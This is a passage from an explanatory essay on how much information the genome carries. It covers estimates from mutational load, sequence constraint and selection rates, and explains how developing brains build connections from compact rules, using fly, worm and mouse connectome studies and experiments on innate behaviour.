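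Graur's argument gives an implausibly low ceiling unless harmful mutations are assumed to be rare. His 15 per cent figure uses the lowest mutation rate in the literature and assumes that only 4 per cent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. His own best estimate, from proteins, is 40 per cent. With that figure, a genome only 5 per cent functional would require 12 children per person. He acknowledges that if even 20 per cent were harmful, the ceiling would drop below 2 per cent, "which is clearly false", and infers that harmful mutations must be a very small share.

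Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, object instead that Graur's formula compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. If 5 per cent of the genome is functional and a typical harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1 per cent, the chance that any given person has none is about e⁻³²⁰, so no such person has ever lived. Their own comparison is with the fittest individual likely to occur among a billion people, whose fitness would need to be only 1.56 times the average. If the whole genome were functional, this would still rise to only 7.4 times. They take no position on the true share, but their objection is a good one and leaves little support for the 15 per cent ceiling. The case for a functional share near 10 per cent depends on the comparisons between genomes.

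### Protein-coding sequence

Genes' instructions for proteins are the best understood part of the genome. They make up 1.5 per cent of it and would fill 12 megabytes. The constrained part of these instructions is smaller. Rands and colleagues report that 8.6 million letters make up 26 per cent of that part, which implies a total of 33 million letters, or 8 megabytes.

Even that figure is too high, because the genetic code is redundant. Three letters take six bits to store, but they specify one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and that choice takes only 4.3 bits. The 33 million letters encode 11 million amino acids, so specifying the proteins takes about 6 megabytes. Proteins also tolerate many substitutions. Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging base pair mammalian constraint to understand genetic variation and human disease*, found that 57.6 per cent of coding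 letters were significantly constrained across mammals.

Most of the 60 to 85 megabytes therefore lies outside the protein code. Much of it controls when, where and how strongly cells use their genes.

### Why two bits per letter is too many

A letter carries two full bits only if selection insists on one of the four possibilities. If two letters work equally well, the site carries one bit, and if any letter will do, it carries none. In general, the information at a site is

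2 − *H* bits, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and *p*ᵢ is the share of the time that each letter occupies the site in the long run. Suppose one letter holds the site 90 per cent of the time and the other three divide the rest equally. *H* is then 0.63, and the site carries about 1.4 bits. The pattern shows up clearly in genes: Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 74.1 per cent of coding positions where every change alters the protein, but at only 18.5 per cent of those where no change does.

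The insertion-and-deletion method can count a letter towards the 253 million because its presence matters, even if its identity does not. For example, an extra letter in a gene shifts the reading of everything after it, so selection will remove the insertion even if the neighbouring letters could be swapped freely. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, separates "literal" DNA, where the order of letters is under selection, from "indifferent" DNA, where only the presence of the sequence is. Indifferent DNA can be essential to an animal while containing hardly any information beyond its length.

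Interactions between letters cause a deeper difficulty, which Peck and Waxman (2025) illustrate with a standard computer model in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* They first apply the simple count, which takes 7 per cent of a 700-megabyte genome and gives 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. Then they consider a genome of five million random letters in which the effect of each letter depends on all the others. Selection improves this genome by only about 17 mutations before any further single change would do harm. Purifying selection then protects every letter, so the simple count gives ten million bits, even though selection set only about 17 of the letters and the rest are as random as they were at the start.

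Copying that organism would still require copying all five million letters, but they hold very little information about what makes an organism succeed. A completely different sequence might have done as well. Real genomes lie between this extreme and the opposite one, in which each letter has an independent effect. The amount of information that selection has put in the genome is therefore less than 60 to 85 megabytes, but nobody knows how much less.

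Other errors go in the opposite direction, because constraint can be too weak or too recent to detect, and a species can have useful new sequences that its relatives lack. These errors would have to be large to cancel the first kind.

### Compression and Kurzweil's estimate

The compressed size of the raw sequence doesn't measure how much usable information the genome carries. The best programs still need a little under 0.6 gigabytes for a human genome, at least seven times the constrained amount. Functionless DNA can be very hard to compress because it accumulates random mutations, all of which must be recorded to reproduce the sequence exactly. Vital sequences can also be easy to compress if they are present in many copies.

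Models trained on DNA show a related mismatch. *GENERator* (2025) compares two versions of a model that predicts genome sequence, one trained on 2 trillion letters of all kinds and the other on 386 billion letters from annotated genes. The version trained on everything had lower prediction error, which is closely related to better compression. The version trained on genes did better on biological tasks, so predicting a lot of DNA is evidently different from identifying the parts that matter.

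The best-known small estimate of the genome's information comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, he put the genome at about 50 million bytes after lossless compression, which preserves every letter. He assigned about half of this, 25 million bytes, to the brain. His earlier book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes for the whole genome. Kurzweil took these numbers as evidence that the brain's design is simple enough for engineers to work out.

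The biologist PZ Myers replied in a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* (2010), that the genome does not contain a design for the brain that an engineer could read. A brain develops through a long sequence of stages, as proteins fold and bind to one another and cells signal to their neighbours. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from its DNA sequence, and was using the genome only to put an upper limit on how much design information a brain starts with.

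Both of them have a point, for the reason that Rule 110 illustrates: instructions can be short and still take enormous work to run.

Exact compression of the genome gives hundreds of megabytes, not the 50 that Kurzweil estimated. He expected repeated sequences to compress to almost nothing, but the copies have mutated separately since they spread, and the compressed file has to record their differences. His figure is a reasonable guess at how much of the genome selection maintains, even though compression doesn't produce it.

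### The share that concerns the brain

Kurzweil's division in half was also a guess. The obvious way to improve on it is to count the genes that brain cells use. The Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-led catalogue of where human genes are active, lists about four fifths of all protein-coding genes as active in the brain. Most of these are also active in other organs, because neurons, like other cells, have to produce energy, repair their DNA and dispose of waste. Roughly 2,600 genes, or 13 per cent of all protein-coding genes, are markedly more active in the brain than elsewhere.

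If regulatory DNA divided in the same proportions, those two shares of 63 megabytes would be about 50 and 8 megabytes. Neither is a real bound. The larger figure includes machinery that yeast also needs, which has no bearing on how neurons connect. The smaller one leaves out genes that shape the brain but also act elsewhere in the body, such as those for the signals that guide both growing nerve fibres and blood vessels. The same protein can do housekeeping in one cell and wiring in the next, so genes can't be separated cleanly into those that wire the brain and those that don't.

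In December 2025 Patel asked Adam Marblestone how many megabases (millions of letters) of DNA the brain takes, and Marblestone answered, "I don't know." He said much of the genome goes towards having a working cell at all, and suggested counting the genes that distinguish one type of brain cell from another and specify how they connect. That count would at least measure something relevant to wiring, though regulatory DNA would still be difficult to assign.

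### What is new in humans

The inherited difference between humans and chimpanzees is easier to bound, because the two species share most of what they need. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, counted about 35 million single-letter differences and five million insertions and deletions. Roughly half of these changes arose in the human lineage.

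Suppose someone had the common ancestor's genome and wanted a list of edits to turn it into a human one. Picking out which 17.5 million of 3.1 billion positions changed takes about 8.9 bits per change, by the same kind of formula as for a graph of synapses. Naming the new letter takes another 1.6 bits. The whole list comes to

17.5 million changes × 10.5 bits = 184 million bits, or 23 megabytes.

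Insertions and deletions might add another 10 megabytes. But most of these changes fell in DNA with no function. If 8.2 per cent of the single-letter changes are in functional DNA, those take up just under 2 megabytes. Even this is probably an overestimate, because functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest, many of its changes have little effect, and the total includes changes that affect skin, muscle and gut as well as the brain.

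Some relevant changes take very little information to describe. *The functional and evolutionary impacts of human-specific deletions in conserved elements* (Xue et al., 2023) reports about 10,000 places where humans have lost a few letters of DNA that other mammals conserve, concentrated particularly near genes that act in the brain. At a generous 40 bits each, the full list would take 50 kilobytes.

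The 2-megabyte figure leaves out the parts of an ape genome that do not line up simply with another ape's. Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that these parts make up between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of the genome. Much of this is repetitive sequence, but it also includes duplicated genes, a few of which affect the growth of the human cortex.

A small number of genetic changes can still have large effects, especially if they mostly enlarge what was already there. Marblestone thinks much of the human cortex is a scaled-up version of the mouse's, and Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new neurobiological principle. If they are right, the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees, a few megabytes at most, did not have to describe a new kind of brain. Very little of what adult humans know and chimpanzees don't could be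 stored in those few megabytes as explicit facts.

### How fast selection can write

The letters in today's genome limit what evolution can have stored. Another approach asks how quickly selection could have stored it.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first well-known calculation in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic adaptive information in higher organisms* (1961). He considered a useful variant that starts at frequency *p*₀ in a population and spreads until everyone has it. He counted this as a gain of log₂(1/*p*₀) bits, because selection makes certain an outcome that would have had probability *p*₀ by luck alone. As the variant spreads, carriers of the other variants leave fewer offspring, so the population loses some of its reproduction. In the simplest case, with one set of chromosomes and weak selection of strength *s*, a variant at frequency *p* rises by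 *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation while the population loses a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of its reproduction. Dividing the loss by the rise gives a loss of 1/*p* per unit increase in frequency, which adds up to ln(1/*p*₀) over the whole spread. The loss per bit is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of *s*.

Kimura supposed that a species could devote about 0.2 of its reproduction per generation to such replacements, enough to gain 0.29 bits. He estimated that this would add up to roughly 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period.

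The same rate gives a total for the human lineage. Assume that it separated from the chimpanzee's 6.5 million years ago, that a generation lasts 25 years, and that selection spent the full 0.2 on new information in every generation:

6.5 million years ÷ 25 = 260,000 generations
260,000 × 0.29 bits = 75,000 bits, or about 9 kilobytes.

Robert Worden reached a similar conclusion about the brain in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995). He argued that the genetic information expressed in any one part of the body can grow only as fast as selection on that part allows, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. He estimated that human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most 5 kilobytes of design information, and expected the whole brain to need on the order of 100 kilobytes. He thought 5 kilobytes was too little for a specialised language organ, unless it relied heavily on abilities other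 primates already had.

These limits seem to conflict with the comparisons between genomes. About 220 million constrained letters lie outside the protein code, and half of them became functional within the last 130 million years or so. At two bits each, those 110 million letters amount to 220 million bits, but Kimura's rate allows only 38 million over the same period, even with a new generation every year. Part of the explanation may be that selection did not have to choose most of those letters. A random stretch of DNA that happens to bind a useful protein can become functional without any change, and purifying selection will then preserve letters that arose by chance, as in Peck and Waxman's example. Rands and colleagues also note that new regulatory sequences often take over the job of old ones, so turnover need not add information.

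Kimura's limit may also be too strict, because it is calculated as if each gene replacement required its own set of deaths from selection. The physicist David MacKay modelled how fast selection can add information to a genome in chapter 19 of *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). He treats a genome as a string of *G* bits and fitness as the number of bits in the right state, and the better half of the offspring survive in each generation. Without sex, children differ from their parents only by new mutations, and the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, children inherit different mixtures of their parents' good and bad bits. Their fitness then varies by about √*G*, so keeping the better half can raise average fitness by a similar amount.

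For *G* = 250 million, √*G* is about 16,000 bits per generation, some 50,000 times Kimura's rate. At that pace selection would run out of bits to correct after tens of thousands of generations. But the model is very favourable to selection because it assumes that every bit has an equal and independent effect, that the correct values never change, and that survival depends only on the score. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues point out that in real populations chance affects an individual's number of offspring more than its intrinsic fitness does.

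Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived an upper bound on information gain that covers many kinds of selection, mutation and recombination. They measure information by how far selection has moved a population's mix of genotypes from what mutation and chance would produce. The gain per generation cannot exceed the cost of selection multiplied by the population size. For an effective population of 10,000, that could raise the 9-kilobyte total to about 90 megabytes, more than all the constrained DNA in the genome can hold. Actual gains may be far below this bound, but it is too high to show that human evolution added only a few kilobytes.

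They also found that the amount of selection needed to maintain information depends on how the genome stores it. Holding a single site to one of two letters takes more total selection than spreading one bit across many sites, each under weak selection. Since most traits, including those of the brain, depend on many genes, a count of protected letters could be a poor guide to how much information selection has specified.

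The table converts letters to megabytes at two bits each, except where it says otherwise.

| What the estimate covers | Letters | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, as storage | 3.1 billion | 779 |
| Limit from harmful mutations, 15% (Graur) | 470 million | 117 |
| Constrained across 240 mammals (Christmas and colleagues) | at least 332 million | 83 |
| Constrained, from insertions and deletions (Rands and colleagues) | 253 million | 63 |
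| Noncoding only, from human variation (Di and colleagues) | 215–276 million | 54–69 |
| Constrained across primates (Kuderna and colleagues) | 157 million | 39 |
| Constrained protein-coding sequence | 33 million | 8 (6 as amino acids) |
| Whole genome, Kurzweil's guess | – | 50 |
| Brain, Kurzweil's guess | – | 25 |
| Brain, Worden's expectation | – | 0.1 |
| Gained since the Cambrian, at Kimura's rate | – | 12.5 |
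| Single-letter human changes since the chimpanzee split, in functional DNA, as a list of edits | 1.4 million | under 2 |
| Gained since the chimpanzee split, at Kimura's rate | – | 0.009 |
| Human–chimpanzee brain difference, Worden's limit | – | 0.005 |

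## How developing brains turn few instructions into many connections

Growing brains build most of their connections by reusing a small set of molecules and rules. Each young neuron sends out an axon, the fibre that will carry its signals to other cells. At the axon's tip, a growth cone senses nearby molecules and turns towards some and away from others. The genome has to specify the molecules, where cells make them and how growth cones respond, but not the path of each axon.

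### Chemical matching and gradients

In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs, which can regrow them, and turned the eyes upside down in their sockets. After the nerves grew back, the animals lunged downwards at food above them, and practice never corrected the mistake. The axons had returned to their original targets even though those connections now misdirected the animals, so feedback from behaviour could not have guided the regrowth.

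Sperry proposed that axons carry chemical markers that match markers on their target cells, an idea he called chemoaffinity. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022) write in *Constructive connectomics* that its main claims are now widely accepted. Giving every axon its own marker would take far too many molecules, but Sperry saw that two marker gradients at right angles would be enough. The amount of one marker would give a cell's position from left to right, and the amount of the other its position from top to bottom, like longitude and latitude.

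Biologists later found molecules that behave this way. In mice, the retinal cells that send axons to the brain make a receptor called EphA, and cells nearer the ear make much more of it than cells nearer the nose. Many of their axons grow into a midbrain region called the superior colliculus, where the level of ephrin-A, a protein that repels axons with EphA, rises from front to back. Axons with a lot of EphA stop near the front, while the others grow further back. A second family of receptors and ephrins sorts the axons along the other axis. In 2000, researchers engineered mice in which roughly half of these retinal cells, scattered among the others, made extra EphA. The mice grew two maps of the retina instead of one. Axons evidently sort themselves by how much receptor they have compared with their neighbours.

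The human optic nerve has about a million axons. A list assigning each one to its own place among a million would need log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. Encoding two receptors of about 1,000 amino acids each and two ephrins of about 300 each takes about 11,000 bits, at 4.3 bits per amino acid. Real maps use several proteins of each kind, and the genome must also specify where cells make them, but the total is still a small fraction of what the list would need. An eye with ten million axons could use the same proteins.

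Even this rule contains a little knowledge of the world, because neighbouring points in an image often belong to the same object, and the map sends their signals to neighbouring cells.

### Labels drawn at random

A neuron's branches need to spread out instead of clumping together, but they also need to cross the branches of similar neurons. Each neuron must therefore have some way of telling its own branches from those of others. Fruit flies manage this largely with one gene, *Dscam1*. The gene contains alternative versions of several segments, and a cell uses one version of each when it makes the protein. Three of these segments form the part outside the cell, with 12, 48 and 33 versions:

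12 × 48 × 33 = 19,008 possible outer parts.

Two Dscam1 proteins bind strongly only if their outer parts match, and binding makes the branches that carry them move apart. Each neuron makes a small, largely random selection of the protein's many versions. Its branches repel one another because they all carry the same selection, while a neighbour's branches almost always carry a different one.

The fly genome stores 93 segments that combine to make 19,008 labels. It doesn't need to store which neuron has which label, because any assignment works as long as neighbours differ. When researchers engineered flies that could make only one label, each neuron's branches still avoided one another. But they also avoided the branches of other neurons, which they would normally overlap.

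### Activity before the eyes open

Gradients produce only a rough map, because an axon's first branches spread too widely. In mice, the brain refines the map during the roughly two weeks between birth and the opening of the eyes. Waves of activity sweep across the retina without any light, so neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time and distant cells usually do not. Synapses on a target cell grow stronger if they are active together and weaker if they are active alone. Branches in the wrong place are active at different times from those around them, so they lose their synapses. Mice with a mutation that disrupts the early waves still form a correctly oriented map, but their axons' branches stay too spread out.

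Here the brain applies a learning rule to waves of activity that the retina itself generates. These waves contain information about which retinal cells are neighbours, but not about particular objects. A genome can therefore use a learning rule to finish an inborn circuit, so evidence of a learning rule does not show that the circuit came from experience of the world.

### Addresses from cell lineages

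Gradients explain how axons find their places within one region. Kerstjens and colleagues ask how a genome could guide axons across the whole brain. They roughly estimate that a naive code for the mouse's connections would take at least 10 terabytes, while its genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. The graph formula gives a smaller total of 0.2 to 1.8 terabytes for 100 million neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Even the lowest figure is a few hundred times the size of the genome.

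Their proposal begins with cell division. When a cell divides, its two daughters usually stay close together, and their patterns of gene activity differ only slightly from their mother's. If *c* is a cell's pattern of gene activity and *δ* is the change at a division, then

*c*(daughter) = *c*(mother) + *δ*

A cell's pattern is therefore the founding cell's pattern plus every change along its line of descent. Closely related cells end up near one another and have similar patterns. The descendants of an early ancestor fill a large region, and the descendants of later ancestors fill smaller regions within it. The patterns thus form an address system, like a country divided into towns and streets.

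An axon could use these addresses by retracing its neuron's family tree. Its growth cone would first move toward tissue that resembled its own neuron, then toward tissue that resembled an ancestor of that neuron, and then toward tissue on another branch of the tree, until it reached a distant cousin. If two directions improved the match, the axon would divide and follow both. The genome would not have to store the intermediate stops, because the family tree provides them.

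To test the idea, Kerstjens and colleagues used an atlas of the activity of about 2,000 genes in small blocks of mouse brain, from 11.5 days after conception to 56 days after birth. They repeatedly split the blocks into two groups according to the largest difference in gene activity, without considering where the blocks came from. When they put the blocks back in place, the groups formed continuous regions nested inside one another. Random sets of about 50 genes gave much the same result, but the pattern disappeared when the data were shuffled. In simulations, axons that followed the addresses reached points up to about 10 millimetres from where they started, compared with at most a block or two when the data were shuffled. Moderate noise hardly changed the axons' routes.

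This is good evidence that the brain contains addresses that axons could follow, but it does not show that axons follow them. To do so, a growth cone would have to recreate ancestral patterns for at least some genes, and the evidence that it can is indirect. The simulations also used the brain at 28 days after birth, long after most major routes have formed. The resulting connections looked anatomically reasonable, but Kerstjens and colleagues did not compare them with a measured connectome, a map of all the connections in a nervous system.

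### Recovering rules from the worm

A full list of the worm *C. elegans*'s neural connections would fit in its genome, so the worm can be used to test whether evolution uses rules even when a list would fit. In *A Genetic Model of the Connectome*, Barabási and Barabási (2020) looked for traces of such rules in the worm's wiring. Suppose that eight neurons each have a different combination of three genes on or off, and that a rule connects every neuron with the first gene off to every neuron with the first two genes on. Four neurons send connections and two receive them, so this single rule makes eight connections. It leaves a recognisable pattern, called a biclique, in which every sender connects to every receiver.

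The worm has far more large bicliques than chance would produce. For example, it has 173 with three senders and six receivers, compared with an average of 0.9 in randomised networks in which each neuron kept its number of connections. Of the worm's synapses, 94.6 per cent belong to at least one biclique of a size that is significantly more common than in the randomised networks.

But neurons can form bicliques because they lie side by side and touch the same neighbours, and the randomised networks did not account for position. Barabási and Barabási accept that closeness may contribute, and one of their examples shows how much it matters. A rule based on three genes in the senders and three in the receivers predicted 189 connections, but only 31 exist, and the neurons in 153 of the 158 missing pairs never touch.

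Kovács, Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system*, dealt with this problem by considering only neurons in contact. Their model is

*B* = *XOX*ᵀ

where *X* records which genes are active in which neurons, *B* records which neurons connect, and *O* contains the rules. Each entry in *O* gives the chance that a neuron with one gene active will connect to a neuron with another. They knew *X* and *B*, at least in part, and solved for *O*, with a penalty that favoured simpler sets of rules.

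Kovács and colleagues applied the model to gap junctions, which are channels that pass electrical signals directly between cells. Worms build them from proteins called innexins. Among 185 neurons at the front of the worm, 5,592 pairs touch but only 601 have gap junctions. The model identified 19 pairings of innexins that seem to promote gap junctions, including all five for which the researchers could find earlier experimental support. They put the odds of including all five by chance at about 1 in 100,000.

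The 14 new pairings are less certain. The 18 innexins in the data make 171 possible pairings, of which about four should pass the statistical threshold by chance. A third of the neurons had no recorded innexin, although every class of neuron forms gap junctions. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* now provides better data, covering gene activity in all 302 neurons. The worm seems to use molecular rules for some of its connections, but nobody has yet recovered a set of rules that reproduces the whole network.

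Researchers can also find regularity in wiring without genetic data. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, looked for shorter exact descriptions of connectomes from worms, flies, a marine worm and a sea squirt larva. They could compress every connectome, and the larger ones generally compressed further. This is expected if larger nervous systems rely more on repetition, but the method cannot distinguish whether genes, geometry or experience produced that repetition.

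### Repeated circuits in the cortex

The cortex may repeat one basic circuit, called the canonical circuit, with minor variations. The Zurich neuroscientists Douglas and Martin helped develop this idea. In the circuit's classic form, signals enter the cortex's fourth layer, pass to the third and leave through the fifth.

In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) argue that a few tables of connections between cell types capture much of the cortex's wiring. They cite a reconstruction of one column of mouse cortex in which the same arrangement of inhibitory cells recurs in each layer. Some of these cells suppress the main excitatory cells, and others suppress the first group. Whether two cells connect depends on both their types and whether their fibres come close enough to touch.

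Newer measurements have added strong connections to the classic circuit, running directly from the fourth layer to the fifth and from the fifth back to the second and third. Cells of the same type can also have different partners. In the mouse's main visual area, some cells in the upper layers send axons to one neighbouring area and some to another, and the two groups make few connections with each other. A table with one entry for each pair of broad types would not show that division. Granier and colleagues still regard the repeated part as the best starting point for models, but nobody has measured what share of the cortex's wiring it accounts for.

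### The fly brain as a measured case

Researchers can measure this kind of compression in the complete brain of an adult fruit fly. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, classified the neurons in a connectome with 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connections, counting all the synapses from one neuron to another as one connection. They assigned 131,811 of the neurons to 8,453 types. Treating each type as a single node cuts the number of nodes about 16-fold.

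As a graph, the full set of connections takes

15.1 million × log₂(e × 139,255² ÷ 15.1 million) = 178 million bits, or 22 megabytes.

The fly's reference genome has about 144 million letters, which can hold 36 megabytes. A bare list of the fly's connections would take up three fifths of that, so it would fit. The counting argument against such a list in humans therefore doesn't quite rule one out in flies.

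A table of types needs one yes-or-no entry for each ordered pair:

8,453² = 71 million bits, or 8.9 megabytes.

This saves less than expected from the 16-fold drop in nodes, because the table uses a bit for every pair, including the many that never connect, while the graph formula counts bits only for connections that exist. For a fair comparison, the type table should be encoded as a graph too.

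Schlegel and colleagues matched 3,643 cell types across two flies and found 572,980 type-to-type connections among them in at least one of three brain halves, or 4.3 per cent of the possible pairs. They don't give a count for the whole brain, but if it has the same density, its type table would take about 2.3 megabytes. Among the matched types, 16 per cent of the connections have more than ten synapses, and these contain about 79 per cent of all the synapses. A table of these strong connections alone would take about half a megabyte.

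| Description of the fly brain's wiring | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no table of all pairs of neurons | 19.4 billion | 2.4 gigabytes |
| Connections between neurons, as a graph | 178 million | 22 megabytes |
| Yes-or-no table of all pairs of types | 71 million | 8.9 megabytes |
| Connections between types, as a graph (extrapolated) | 18 million | 2.3 megabytes |
| Strong connections between types, as a graph (extrapolated) | 4.3 million | 0.5 megabytes |

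Grouping neurons by type and dropping weak connections makes the description about 40 times shorter. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that such a scheme could be one form of the genomic bottleneck. The scheme loses information, since nobody could rebuild the original connectome from the table.

The table also leaves out the number of cells of each type, which would add only a few kilobytes, and the strength of each connection. More seriously, it omits which members of one type connect to which members of another. It also lacks instructions for making the 8,453 cell types and guiding their axons to the right places. The genome presumably contains genes that produce the pattern in the table as cells grow and touch, rather than the table itself. Those instructions might be shorter than the table if a few surface proteins account for many entries, or longer if every type needs a lot of its own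 regulatory DNA.

A model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways shows why the choice of individual cells matters. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1,513,231 connections but only 734 free parameters. Those parameters cover only how each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of connected types. The researchers took the wiring from measurements, so the 734 values are not enough to specify this part of the brain.

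That wiring is still highly compressible, because the fly's visual system repeats the same arrangement in column after column. The model has 721 columns, with about 2,100 connections per column. At a generous 22 bits per connection to record the two cell types, their relative positions and the number of synapses, one column takes about 46,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. A graph of all 1.5 million connections would take 2.2 megabytes. Some of this compression comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' assumption that the columns are identical.

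The researchers trained the 734 parameters so that the model could detect motion in video, without using any recordings of neural activity. Together, the trained models correctly predicted whether cells prefer light to increase or decrease for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. With the measured wiring but random parameters, the model still predicted these preferences well, but it poorly predicted which directions of motion cells respond to. When the researchers gave the model only the connections between types, it predicted neural activity poorly even after training. Detecting motion depends on comparing signals from neighbouring points, and a table of connections between cell types does not record which neighbours connect.

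The fly's visual wiring is thus a real counterpart to the imaginary mouse's detector, because its compact pattern of connections already determines part of what the circuit does before anyone adjusts the other parameters.

### Differences that genes do not specify

The left and right halves of one brain have the same genome, so comparing them shows how precisely development follows its instructions. Schlegel and colleagues found that the number of neurons confined to the central brain differed by only 27, or 0.1 per cent, between the two sides. About one type of neuron in six differed in number between the sides, usually by very few cells.

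The connections varied more. Only about 60 per cent of type-to-type connections on one side of the brain also appeared on the other. Most of the unmatched ones were weak, and connections with more than ten synapses appeared in other brain halves over 90 per cent of the time. Connections also varied in strength. Those with 30 synapses on the left averaged 31 on the right, but a quarter of them had 21 or fewer there. Some of these differences are mistakes in the map. When the researchers simulated errors in detecting and assigning synapses, 65 per cent of the variation in strength fell within the range that such errors could produce.

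Across two flies, 53 per cent of the connections in one brain also appeared in the other. The flies differed in genes and upbringing, so the mismatches can't be attributed to chance alone. The largest difference was in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells. One fly had about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, and the other had 1,917 on the side that researchers mapped. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that diet may have contributed, because larvae that get too little protein can develop more of one type of Kenyon cell.

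That type was almost twice as common in the first fly, but each cell received input from fewer kinds of smell-carrying neuron, an average of just under six instead of nearly nine. The population's total share of input stayed about the same. A rule that divides the available input among however many cells exist would produce this result, but a fixed list of connections would not.

Each Kenyon cell also receives a largely random mixture of inputs, so different smells activate different sets of cells, and the fly can learn what each set means. The genome therefore doesn't need to specify each cell's inputs or encode which smells will matter.

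Chance can affect behaviour too. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues cite work on a group of neurons in the fly's visual system whose wiring varies at random between individuals. These differences are not heritable, but they help explain why flies differ in how they orient towards objects.

### Whether random wiring is useful

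Lachi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that evolution may benefit from randomness in the brain's wiring. In their model, the genome stores the average strength of the connections between each pair of cell types and how much those strengths vary. Each new brain draws its connection strengths at random from the resulting distributions. One genome can therefore produce many different brains, and the information needed to describe the wiring grows with the number of cell types rather than the number of neurons.

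Lachi and colleagues first tested how well their random networks could classify images before the networks had any training of their own. They compared them with networks from an earlier method, in which a small "genomic" network sets every weight exactly. The exact method did better under mild compression, and the random method did better under heavy compression. The researchers infer that randomness may be especially helpful to animals with large brains. But only the random method uses a table of cell types to encode weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness.

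They then used the model to control simulated bodies. With 128 cell types, a four-legged "ant" scored about 75 per cent as much as it did with an uncompressed network. Performance declined slowly as they reduced the number of types, then dropped sharply at around 16. When they drew 100 controllers for a robot from one genome, some did well on rough ground and others on stairs, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. A population this varied might include some individuals suited to whatever conditions came next.

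In the ant task, the random networks also scored higher on average than a single network with every connection set to its average strength. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because training selected for good performance from the random networks and never from the average one. A fairer comparison would use a network whose fixed connection strengths were trained directly.

Lachi and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept, not an account of how brains evolved. The model shows that a genome can produce networks that work at birth even when individual connections form by chance. It is harder to establish whether natural selection has favoured the randomness itself, because development would be noisy anyway and greater precision might require too many resources.

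## What animals can do before they have learned

A baby who takes a first step at twelve months may be able to walk because muscles and nerves have grown, not because of a year of learning. Maturation is change that follows much the same course whatever the animal experiences, whereas the content of learning depends on experience, so two rats that grow up in different barns learn different layouts. Experimenters separate the two by taking away the relevant experience and checking whether the ability still appears.

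Failure in a deprivation experiment is ambiguous. Some circuits form on their own but deteriorate without use, so an animal that lacks an ability after long deprivation may once have had it. Success is easier to interpret, provided the animal had no other way to practise.

### Webs, burrows and maps

A female garden spider dies months before her eggs hatch, so her young never see her build a web. They also need little practice. Biologists have kept young garden spiders in tubes too narrow to hold a web, and the spiders built normal webs soon after their release.

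Deer mice allow a sharper test, because related species dig different burrows. According to *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, they all dig with the same rhythmic head and limb movements, but most species build small, simple burrows or none. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber, and an escape tunnel that climbs from the nest and stops just below the surface.

*Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* reports that mice from laboratory colonies several generations old still dig the kind of burrow typical of their species. These mice have had no burrows to copy, and the fostering experiments that Zador cites also rule out learning from the mother.

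The oldfield mouse's burrow probably evolved through changes at only a few places in the genome, which separately affect the length of the entrance tunnel and the presence of the escape tunnel. Ehrlich and Feldman doubted that evolution could easily alter one inborn behaviour without disturbing others, but here it seems to have altered two parts of a single behaviour independently. The burrow prepares the mouse for a predator it has never met, but the genetic changes need not encode a plan of the burrow. In a mouse that already digs, one change might keep it digging for longer, and another might make it dig upwards once the nest is finished.

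The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular spot. In 2010, groups in London and Trondheim recorded from rat pups about two and a half weeks old as they began to explore outside the nest. The pups' place cells already worked, and the cells that signal which way the head is pointing resembled those of adults. The place cells became more reliable over the following weeks, and the recordings alone cannot show whether growth or practice improved them. Still, the earliest recordings support Zador's view that the tendency to make maps is inborn.

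### Fish without nerve impulses

An animal reared in the dark sees nothing, but its nervous system still generates its own activity, such as the retinal waves that refine a mouse's visual map. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) removed both visual input and self-generated activity from young zebrafish in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*.

When the whole scene slides to one side, a six-day-old zebrafish turns and swims the same way, which keeps it from drifting in a stream. Researchers projected moving stripes and counted how often the fish turned in the correct direction. Normal fish made 96.7 per cent of their turns correctly. Fish that had never seen light made 94.9 per cent correctly, and already 94 per cent on their first trial.

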